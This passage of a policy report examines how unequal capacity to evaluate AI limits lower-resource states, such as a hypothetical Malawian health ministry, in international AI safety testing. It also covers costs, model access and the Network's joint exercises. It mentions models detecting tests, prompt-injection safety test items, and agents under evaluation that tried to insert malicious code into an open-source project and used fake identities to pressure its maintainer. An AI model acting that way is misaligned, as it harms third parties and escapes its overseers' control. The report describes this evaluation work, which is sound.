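# Unequal capacity to evaluate AI and the participation of lower-resource states in AI safety regimes

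## What is evaluation capacity, and where does international AI safety work depend on it?

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model or system to establish what it can do, how it fails and what risks it poses. Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants to put a chatbot that runs on a foreign company's model into public clinics. The ministry has to decide whether the model is safe for patients who will write to it in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. It cannot test the model, and the only results it has come from the company.

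The case is invented, but many real systems have been used without outside tests. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, cite a count of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Their own search, which also covered Africa, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, found fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years.

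Evaluation capacity is what a state needs to produce its own evidence about AI safety: the model access, computing power, test data, tools, skilled staff, funding and mandate to design, run, repeat and interpret tests. Governments increasingly use evaluations to judge whether advanced AI is safe, and international bodies base their guidance and reports on them. Few states have the capacity to carry them out.

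### What the tests measure

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through work on a pathogen, and whether it could escape its operators' control. Government testing bodies concentrate on these risks and on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Safeguard tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as writing a phishing message, and whether it still refuses when the user rewords the request or changes language. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN expert body, reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English. Low-resource languages have little digital text and few datasets or tools for training and testing AI. Safeguards may also miss local forms of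 misuse, and the panel gives the example of an East African scam that runs through mobile-money platforms in local languages.

Testing a system in the local language and setting shows whether it works for the people who will use it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three studies of commercial face- and speech-recognition services in India. In all three, services that had performed well on Western benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) did much worse on Indian faces and voices.

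The same model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. If testers find that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the ministry still does not know whether it gives the right dose of a malaria drug in Chichewa. The ministry also has to test the whole system its patients will encounter, which includes the model (the trained software) and the instructions, databases and interface around it. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), government testers from ten jurisdictions agreed in early 2026 that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but left open how to do it.

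### What a tester needs

Evaluators without access to a model cannot test it themselves and have to rely on someone else's account. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match records about people. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty could not get access and instead published its method and human rights findings. Governments face a milder form of this problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

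Computing power matters most when evaluators host the model themselves or build a simulated environment for it to act in. Evaluators with too little may manage one run on a small sample, but cannot vary the questions or investigate an odd result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) takes its minimum conditions from a published standard for third-party evaluation. Under that standard, evaluators should have enough computing power for repeated and exploratory testing, the ability to make open-ended queries to the model, sufficient time, and freedom to choose their methods and present their results.

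Test data are the tasks and reference answers. When a language has no test data, evaluators often translate them from English. If a model then fails a question, they cannot easily tell whether the model was at fault or the question made little sense after translation. Adan and colleagues raise this doubt about AfroBench, a benchmark that covers 64 African languages but adapts many of its tasks from English. A model may also have memorised the answers to public test data during training, so evaluators increasingly keep their data private.

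Tools are the software that gives a model tasks, records what it does and scores the result. An institution without its own tools has to borrow them, and so adopts the lender's decisions about what counts as a harmful answer.

A shortage of skilled staff can leave a country supplying data for other people's research. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria contributed fetal ultrasound scans to a study led from Barcelona, but no African institution designed the evaluation or carried out the analysis. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, so Adan and colleagues conclude that hardware was not the obstacle. They point instead to a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority that the African sites could not supply.

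Whether an evaluation can be repeated depends on funding. All twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined ran on time-limited support, such as research grants or free credits from technology companies. Such support can pay for a good study of one model, but rarely for a study of the next version, which may be released within months.

A mandate is the formal authority to test, to publish and to have somebody act on the findings. Without one, a finished evaluation can go to waste. In March 2020 Eticas, the auditing organisation behind Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, delivered an audit of a Latin American child-welfare system that scores 3.9 million children for risk. The auditors found that the system in practice detected poverty. The report never came out, and the findings appeared only in 2026, without the country's name.

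Different institutions may hold these ingredients, and it matters which ones do. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, the power to choose the tests, define harm and set the scoring, from infrastructure authority, control over the computing power, data, funding and model access an evaluation needs. In their sample, African teams that had design authority without full infrastructure authority were at most partially independent. Two projects, one Ugandan and one South African, had both and were highly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve cases are also too few for a statistical result.

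### Access, timing and scoring

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This is enough to check a chatbot's medical answers in Chichewa, but it is a poor basis for ruling out hidden behaviour, because a model may detect a test and behave differently during it.

Access to a model's internals allows other methods, such as training a classifier on the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to predict whether the model is being honest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that outsiders can check such a classifier on a closed model only if trusted evaluators get deeper access. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters without asking the developer. Open-weight models are therefore the natural choice for a small institute learning these methods,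 but they do not help a ministry whose supplier uses a closed model.

Testing before release can still change what a developer ships. None of the African projects in Adan and colleagues' sample documents access to a model at that stage, so their evidence came after the developer had decided what to ship. Tests after release can catch failures that appear only with real users, and they can be supplemented with incident reports and usage data. A government can also act on this later evidence because it controls its own deployments. For the ministry, the date its clinics start using the chatbot matters more than the release date.

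Large tests produce more answers than people have time to read, so evaluators often use an automated judge, an AI model that scores another model's answers. A judge that misreads the language will pass bad answers or fail good ones. Adan and colleagues report that when several governments tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in 2025, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Evaluators need reviewers who speak the language to find such errors, which is one reason evaluation capacity includes language skills as well as computing power.

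### The bodies that test, advise and convene

An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. An institute can test the models it has access to, publish what it finds and advise its government. National law determines whether anyone must act on its findings or advice.

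Ten governments and regional authorities take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began with a statement of intent at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed that statement and were potential members, but in September the US government confirmed that the last place would go to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. Kenya has been the only African member since the launch.

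The word "safety" was dropped from the name in December 2025, when the members met in San Diego and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a refocusing on the science of measurement. The members have mainly produced guidance and joint testing exercises, in which several members divide the work of an evaluation among themselves. They have published three of these exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They completed their first best-practice document, addressed to third-party evaluators, around the time of their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the latest they have reported.

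Some of this material suits testers with few resources. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a French paper on what to do when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. The evaluator should first establish which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and do more thorough ones only where the light tests pick up a signal. The ministry could follow this advice immediately if it had a few people to do the work.

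The Network has no regulatory power to license models or compel developers to give access to them, and regulators, buyers and evaluators choose how much weight to give its guidance. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes its members as technical organisations, but they also have national interests. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI will advocate for American interests in the Network's discussions, and that the February 2026 consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. Capacity still affects a member's influence, because those that have run no tests can mostly only comment on drafts brought by those that have run many.

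Most countries are outside the Network. Their main forums are two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a first thematic brief on 21 September, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Its task is to synthesise and analyse existing research without prescribing policy, and the resolution gives it no testing role. The panel therefore depends on others' evaluations, and it finds that the evidence on AI's impacts comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. If nobody has tested for a risk in Chichewa, for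 example, the panel can do little more than report the gap.

The International AI Safety Report is an expert assessment separate from the panel, although Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, also chairs the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Kenya, Nigeria, India and China, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition (Bengio, 2026).

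The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member state and meets once a year for up to two days. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The second will take place in New York in May 2027. Governments, companies and civil society use the Dialogue to compare experience. The co-chairs' summary of the first session, as condensed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists computing power, skills and institutional capacity among the divides that shape which countries can govern AI. Neither the Dialogue nor the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can set or enforce rules, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. A government without testers can raise its concerns at the Dialogue, but it will not get test results there.

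### Which states are lower-resource

A lower-resource state is one that lacks much of the capacity to evaluate AI. Most such states are low- or middle-income countries, but the term is not a synonym for "Global South", which has no fixed membership. Galdon Clavell and Magaard use "Global South" for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which excludes China and includes Singapore. By that definition, the Network has two members from the Global South, Singapore and Kenya, which have little in common as testers. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages in the February 2025 exercise on its own platform, whereas there is no published record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

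The contrasts are even larger outside the Network. China had 15% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, according to figures cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and its institutions produced 35 notable models that year. All countries other than China and the United States produced 13 in total. India has approved a national AI programme of roughly $1.25 billion. In the projects that Adan and colleagues studied, Malawi's documented contribution to evaluation is a set of ultrasound scans. Free computing time might change what Malawi could do but would make little difference to China.

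Some rich states lack capacity too. The panel judges that most countries, "including many advanced economies", do not have the expertise to assess frontier models. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model run in the three joint exercises, though Adan and colleagues caution that the documents do not show whether Canada wanted a larger role.

A state can also have some ingredients and lack others. Kenya's institute has a permanent team, a multi-year mandate and staff who can assess answers in Kiswahili, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. It is better placed to test a chatbot's Kiswahili than to test whether a frontier model can attack a network. A state may turn to reliance for what it cannot test, which means using another authority's results to reach its own decision while remaining responsible for that decision. The ministry in Malawi might rely on a foreign institute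 for evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it would have to find someone who had tested the chatbot's answers in Chichewa.

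## How unequal is the capacity to evaluate AI, and what does testing cost?

A safety test of two chatbots in ten languages costs about as much as a new car, and nearly all of that pays for people's time. Testing whether a frontier model can break into a company's network may need only a few hundred dollars of computing, but it also requires specialists, a realistic network to attack and the developer's consent. Few states have all three, and in 2026 even the UK lost the developer's consent for 17 days.

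### Computing power

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) mapped where the big cloud companies rent out AI chips and sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North" hosts chips powerful enough to train advanced models, the "Compute South" hosts chips better suited to running finished models, and the "Compute Desert" hosts none. Adan and colleagues cite the map because countries without local computing power are at a disadvantage in regulating and evaluating AI as well as in developing it. The map is two years old and covers only public cloud services, so it leaves out state supercomputers and companies' private data centres.

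Newer figures by country are incomplete. For example, the count that puts China's share of the computing power in the largest AI clusters at 15% has no figure for Kenya or Malawi. Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 UN Development Programme estimate that only 5% of AI specialists across Africa have adequate computing power.

These gaps matter less for testing than for building models, because a tester only has to run a finished model. With black-box access, the model runs in the developer's data centre and the tester pays by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. A ministry in the Compute Desert can therefore test a closed model if it can pay for the tokens. It needs to own or rent chips only to host an open-weight model.

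Testing a model tends to cost more in low-resource languages, because models tend to break the same sentence into more tokens. Adan and colleagues cite 2024 research that found that speakers of these languages pay more for each unit of useful output. Developers also price in US dollars, so a fall in the local currency can push an evaluation over budget mid-year.

### Staff and institutions

The UK's AISI opened in November 2023 and had a head start in hiring. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical specialists into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Britain also has companies and research groups that test AI systems or verify claims about them, a sector that Cavanaugh and Camilleri put at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. An institute in Nairobi or Addis Ababa has to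 hire from a much smaller pool, and foreign companies can outbid it.

Rich states can also be late to set up an AI security institute. Germany's National Security Council decided to create one only in June 2026, and four cities were still competing to host it in early September, Wählisch (2026) reports in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. Wählisch counts India and Kenya among the countries that already have one, although India does not belong to the Network.

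Budgets are harder to compare than institutions because the sums governments announce cover different things. India's $1.25 billion AI programme pays for far more than testing. The UK has an £11 million fund for innovation in AI assurance, but that money is for developing new technologies and is not AISI's own budget. Neither figure shows how much more AISI can spend on an evaluation than its counterparts in India or Kenya can.

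### A comparison of 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), which the World Internet Conference published in Beijing in November, is the broadest recent comparison. It examines how well prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI at the end of August 2026.

Fewer than 40% of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and for testing whole systems. Nearly half had them for safety research, but only about a fifth had them for controlling how developers and users deploy AI. More than half had such arrangements for taking part in international bodies, standards work and shared evaluation methods, but fewer than 30% had them for exchanging information about risks across borders and holding joint exercises.

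High-income countries did best overall. Upper-middle-income countries and the combined group of lower-middle- and low-income countries were both well behind, at a similar level, but the poorest group was particularly weak in technical safety and evaluation.

Qiao and colleagues ask 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They group the answers under 22 indicators and grade the country on each indicator from S (the best) through A, B and C to D. An S or an A counts as a relatively stable arrangement. They do not combine the grades into a total score or a ranking.

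Four questions decide the grade for adversarial and system testing:

- Have domestic institutions published adversarial test results for a specific model or system?
- Does the country have arrangements for assessing safety before deployment?
- Have domestic institutions published results for a whole system or an AI agent?
- Is there official guidance on how to test?

A country gets an S if the answer to the first three questions is yes. Yes to the first and third is enough for an A, and companies' own safety reports count as evidence. A country with one active AI company could therefore get an A even if nobody in its government can run a test. None of the 130 questions covers how many testers a country has, how much computing power they can use or whether developers give them unreleased models. One question covers whether there is public funding for AI governance, but not how much.

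The cooperation grades are also generous. A country can get an A for taking part in UN or similar discussions, sitting on the international standards committee for AI and hosting a conference, without testing a model. Where Qiao and colleagues ask about joint evaluations, a country that translated prompts, as Kenya did in the Network's exercises, gets the same "yes" as one that ran the models, as Singapore did.

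The sample excludes Kenya and includes only three lower-middle- and low-income countries: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Each country is graded on four indicators for technical safety and evaluation, so the group's result rests on twelve grades, and changing one would move it by about eight percentage points. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, which counts against governments that put little online. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against applying the results to other countries.

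Chinese companies, including Huawei and Alibaba, contributed to the comparison, which grades China. Outsiders can at least check the facts covered by its yes-or-no questions. The comparison shows reasonably well which countries have rules and institutions on paper, but it is a poor guide to which of them can evaluate a frontier model.

### What a multilingual safety test costs

Suppose several health ministries, including Malawi's, want to test two chatbots in ten languages. They give each chatbot about 600 prompts in each language, which produces about 12,000 answers. The table shows the cost, assuming that a million tokens cost $25 and everyone who works on the test earns $20 an hour. The time each task takes is also an assumption.

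| Task | Assumptions | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or adapting the prompts | 6,000 prompts, 10 minutes each | 1,000 hours | $20,000 |
| Generating the answers | 12,000 answers, 1,000 tokens each | 12 million tokens | $300 |
| Reviewing the answers | 12,000 answers, 3 minutes each | 600 hours | $12,000 |
| Total | | | $32,300 |

The model's tokens account for less than 1% of the total cost. If tokens cost four times as much, the model's answers would cost $1,200 and people's time would still make up 96% of the total. Even if reviewers and writers earned only $5 an hour, they would cost $8,000, far more than the tokens.

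The ministries could save money with an automated judge. If the judge processes 2,000 tokens for each answer, including the answer and the scoring instructions, it will use 24 million tokens and cost $600. But automated judges are less reliable in some languages than in others, so people would still have to check some of the scores. Checking one answer in ten would take 60 hours, cost $1,200, and cover only 120 answers per language. If the judge got 10% of those wrong, its true error rate in that language could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. That may be too uncertain for a chatbot that recommends doses of malaria drugs, in which case the ministries would have to pay for more checking.

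A second test with full human review would cost less, at $12,300, because the prompts already exist. This assumes that developers have not trained their models on the prompts in the meantime. Four tests a year would take 2,400 hours of review in ten languages, which is more than one full-time employee could do. The ministries would need a pool of reviewers to call on whenever a developer releases a new version, and a one-off grant would not be enough to maintain it.

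Lower-resource states have an advantage in this kind of test. Malawi has millions of people who can read an answer in Chichewa, including nurses and doctors who can tell whether the advice is safe. A foreign institute, even one with a far larger budget, would have to find and hire them.

### What an agent test costs

Testing an AI agent's ability to attack a network requires a different mix of resources. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had secured the network and not planted a way in. The median model cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The result may overstate what the models could do to a well-defended company, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

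The $168 does not include the network, which specialists had to design and secure. They also had to record what the models did and work out whether the models had really found a way in or had only benefited from a mistake in the setup. AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer cannot do with a closed model because the developer has to arrange it.

Specialists also have to keep the test from doing damage. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Wählisch reports that one tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and not actively monitored it. The institute found the problem itself and published an account. A newer institute with a handful of staff would face the same danger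 with fewer people to watch for it.

Test environments also go out of date quickly. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network until April 2026, but eight months later a model had beaten its hardest one, on which OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. A government that took two years to build its own environment might find on the first day that new models could solve it, and so learn little about how dangerous they were. It would therefore need to keep paying a team to build new environments.

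Money can relieve most of these shortages, but some take longer than others. A ministry with a budget can buy tokens the same day and may be able to recruit reviewers within weeks. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it. People who can build and supervise a cyberattack test are much scarcer. A state can train them, but this takes years, and the state then has to pay them enough to stay.

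The developer's consent is not for sale in the same way.

### Who gets access to the models

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on the developers' goodwill, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. Wählisch warns that an institute could lose access to a company's next model if it criticises the company too strongly, and that the company can advertise that a government tested its model without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded.

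Access to AI models became a diplomatic matter in 2026 because some new models were unusually good at finding software flaws. The US developer Anthropic considered one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. In April it gave the model to roughly 50 partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Others asked to join, including the Indian payment companies Razorpay and Pine Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

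On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It looked for organisations whose software was so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic had worked with the US government, among others, in the weeks before the expansion.

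That criterion favours large suppliers over small countries. A Malawian hospital network could never meet it, although it might benefit when a foreign supplier repaired software its hospitals use. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, named fourteen of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only one that is not high-income, and none is in Africa or Latin America. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, as did the Japanese government, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

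To secure early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, India went through the US government as well as the company. Its IT ministry had spent nearly two months in talks with the US administration, according to an Economic Times report cited in MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*. Few lower-resource states could count on that much attention from the US government.

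Partners in the programme used the model to search their own code. This is useful for defence, but a government cannot learn from it how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it, so joining the programme also did not make an organisation an evaluator. Anthropic said it would give priority to safety testers, among others, in later expansions. When it tested the safeguards on its next model, Fable 5, before release, the only government testers it named were those of the US and the UK.

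#### The US government as gatekeeper

The US government soon began to decide who could use such models. In early June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary system under which federal agencies could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, including those in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply.

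ENISA lost its access after the US order, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" US firms again. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners that the administration had approved. The company objected that this should not become the normal way to release a model, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026).

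In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The administration reversed its decision in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had gone 17 days without new models from the two companies, despite its money, staff and experience.

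A poorer state can get access if it matters enough to a developer or to the US government. In September OpenAI offered Ukraine its Daybreak programme, which provides tools for finding and fixing software flaws, to protect civilian infrastructure from Russian cyberattacks. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. One month's use at that peak would be enough to generate the answers for the ministries' test 25,000 times. Ukraine's access, like the Mythos programme, is for defending networks and gives the government no say in whether a model is safe to release.

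There are good reasons to restrict a model that can find dangerous software flaws, and a badly protected testing centre would be an obvious target for thieves. A lower-resource state could meet one of the developers' conditions by spending money on secure premises, but it could not buy approval from Washington. Waiting is also risky. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without adequate safeguards. A government without early access might then first learn what such a model can do from an attack on its own networks.

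## Who designs and who runs the tests in international exercises?

Joint testing lets a government take part in an evaluation it could not carry out alone. One institute can translate the questions, another can run the model and a third can check the answers. Singapore and the UK helped lead all three of the Network's published exercises. The other members' work ranged from running their own tests to checking translations.

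What a member can do afterwards depends on which of these jobs it had. Staff who check a model's answers in Kiswahili learn a lot about how it fails in that language. But if another institute chose the questions and ran the model, the staff may need its help to try different questions or test the next version.

### Power, access, adequacy and independence

Adan and colleagues describe such arrangements with a framework they call PAAI, after its four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence.

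Power in these exercises consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Adan and colleagues split design authority into two levels: framework authority, the power to set a test's rules, and content authority, the power to add tasks, data or languages within rules that someone else has set. An institute with only content authority can, for example, add its own fraud tasks to a test, but another institute decides which answers pass.

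An evaluator has infrastructure authority if it controls its resources while the funding lasts and no provider can withdraw them at will. A foundation grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own resource, while free computing credits from a technology company give it partial authority.

Access covers the terms on which an evaluator uses other people's resources: who is eligible, for how long, with what restrictions, and whether the evaluator runs the model or only receives its outputs. Adequacy covers the technical quality of a test and its fit with local conditions. A technically excellent test in English could still be of little use to Malawi's health ministry in judging a chatbot that answers in Chichewa.

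Independence is the ability to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue testing without anyone else's approval. Adan and colleagues grade it as none, minimal, partial or high. They record authorship separately, because a co-author may have had no control over the test.

The two kinds of power combine in four ways:

- In extractive collaboration, outsiders control the infrastructure and all or part of the design. Kenya's role in the Network's exercises is an example.
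- In dependent innovation, a team designs its own evaluation but needs other people's resources to run it. The African-language benchmark AfroBench is an example.
- In constrained independence, a team designs and runs its own evaluation, and a shortage of resources limits how far it can go. Lelapa AI, a South African company that built and tested a small language model for African languages, is an example.
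- In execution without design, an institute runs tests that others designed. Adan and colleagues found this only in the Network's exercises, where their example is the EU's AI Office.

"Extractive" is a harsh word for some of the cases it covers, which include both African hospitals that supplied ultrasound scans for a study in Barcelona and a Kenyan government institute that wrote tasks, analysed results and shared authorship. The categories are most useful for identifying what a team lacks. Kenya needs a say in scoring, which a seat on a design committee could provide, while AfroBench needs money or computing credits for its next run.

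### The pilot of November 2024

The US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco. They wanted to learn how several institutes could test one model together. They chose an open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B, and three public benchmarks: school maths problems, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and a test in fourteen languages. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* states that the other members provided "input" but does not describe it.

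The results depended heavily on how each institute ran the test. On the maths problems, the model initially scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the US test. The teams shared their code and logs and found they had used different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different methods of extracting its final answers. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the US team gave it detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, and 73.3 with the UK's simpler instructions. An institute that received only the final figures could not have worked out why they differed.

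The US ran the fourteen-language test, which included Swahili and Yoruba, and gave the model worked examples in English. Adan and colleagues found no record of Africans taking part in that analysis. When discussing the results, the members concluded that working with native speakers might make such tests fairer across languages.

### The multilingual exercise of February 2025

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. Its main part tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worked in ten languages. It also compared an automated judge with human reviewers.

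*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members divided the work. They took about 700 English prompts from three existing datasets and produced versions in nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran all the prompts through the models on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform, and scored the answers with the automated judge. It then sent the other institutes the results, an annotation guide and a tool for calculating the metrics. Each institute checked one to three languages.

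Australia also repeated the tests in Mandarin Chinese, and Japan repeated them in Japanese. Both used the same prompts and settings as Singapore but slightly different computing environments, to see whether that difference changed the results.

The UK led a smaller strand on cybersecurity. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and on an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, each of which the UK ran ten times. Japan and South Korea translated test material, and several members analysed the logs. France supplied a test that another institute ran, as Kenya did five months later.

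The members agreed on prompts and software in advance this time, so they avoided much of the checking they had to do after the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) recommends consistent infrastructure for that reason. Consistent infrastructure also gives more influence to the institutes that build the shared software. Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect have been the main platforms in all three exercises.

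New evaluators are likely to start with the same tools. In July 2026, the Network (NAAIMES) published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide advises most evaluators to begin by surveying public benchmarks and notes that Inspect and Moonshot come with many of them. It does not cover how to build an evaluation from scratch, so a newcomer can use it to learn to run other people's tests competently but will need help elsewhere to write its own.

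### The agent exercise of July 2025

Every member except the US took part in the third exercise, which aimed to find out how to test AI agents. The participants treated the models' scores as secondary. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity.

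Singapore's strand tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and an agent passed only if it refused them outright. Others were innocent requests with a harmful instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent had to read. All the tools were simulated, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to transfer stolen funds. Two other models judged the responses, and people then checked the results. The languages included Hindi and Telugu, although India does not belong to the Network.

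Singapore again ran the main tests, but other institutes in its strand now ran models too. France, which had needed the UK to run its benchmark in February, ran the full set of tasks on a model it hosted itself and tried its own instructions for the automated judge. South Korea varied the size of the models and the randomness of their answers.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and a second set of hacking exercises. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The US influenced this strand without taking part, because its CAISI had built the version of Cybench and the accompanying agents that the institutes used.

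The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the AI Office was one of the three members that ran these tests. Adan and colleagues say it ran the tests without designing them, but this is debatable because they count an institute's own test variations as a contribution to design. According to Seah and colleagues, each of the three institutes then varied settings such as the token limit or the agent's instructions, so the AI Office might deserve some credit for design.

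### Who led, ran and designed

Adan and colleagues created one record for each member in each exercise, 29 in all. Seven records list no role because the pilot's report names only the three leads. The table shows the totals. Leading an exercise or one of its strands also counts as a design contribution.

| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it contributed to design |
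|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it, partly because whoever writes the annotation guide and the scoring instructions has to try them out on real answers. The lead institutes were therefore the first to see the results and to decide what needed fixing.

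Australia ran models in two exercises without leading either. Five outside organisations helped it, including CSIRO's Data61 and the Gradient Institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A government with strong domestic research institutes can draw on their staff for a few months even if its own safety institute is small, but Kenya has fewer such organisations to call on.

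Government accounts differ on Japan's role in the agent exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* names Japan as a joint leader. Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK as leaders, and Adan and colleagues list Japan as a contributor. If the Australian account is right, Japan helped lead an exercise in which it has no recorded model run, which would be an exception to the pattern.

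### Kenya's progress from annotation to design

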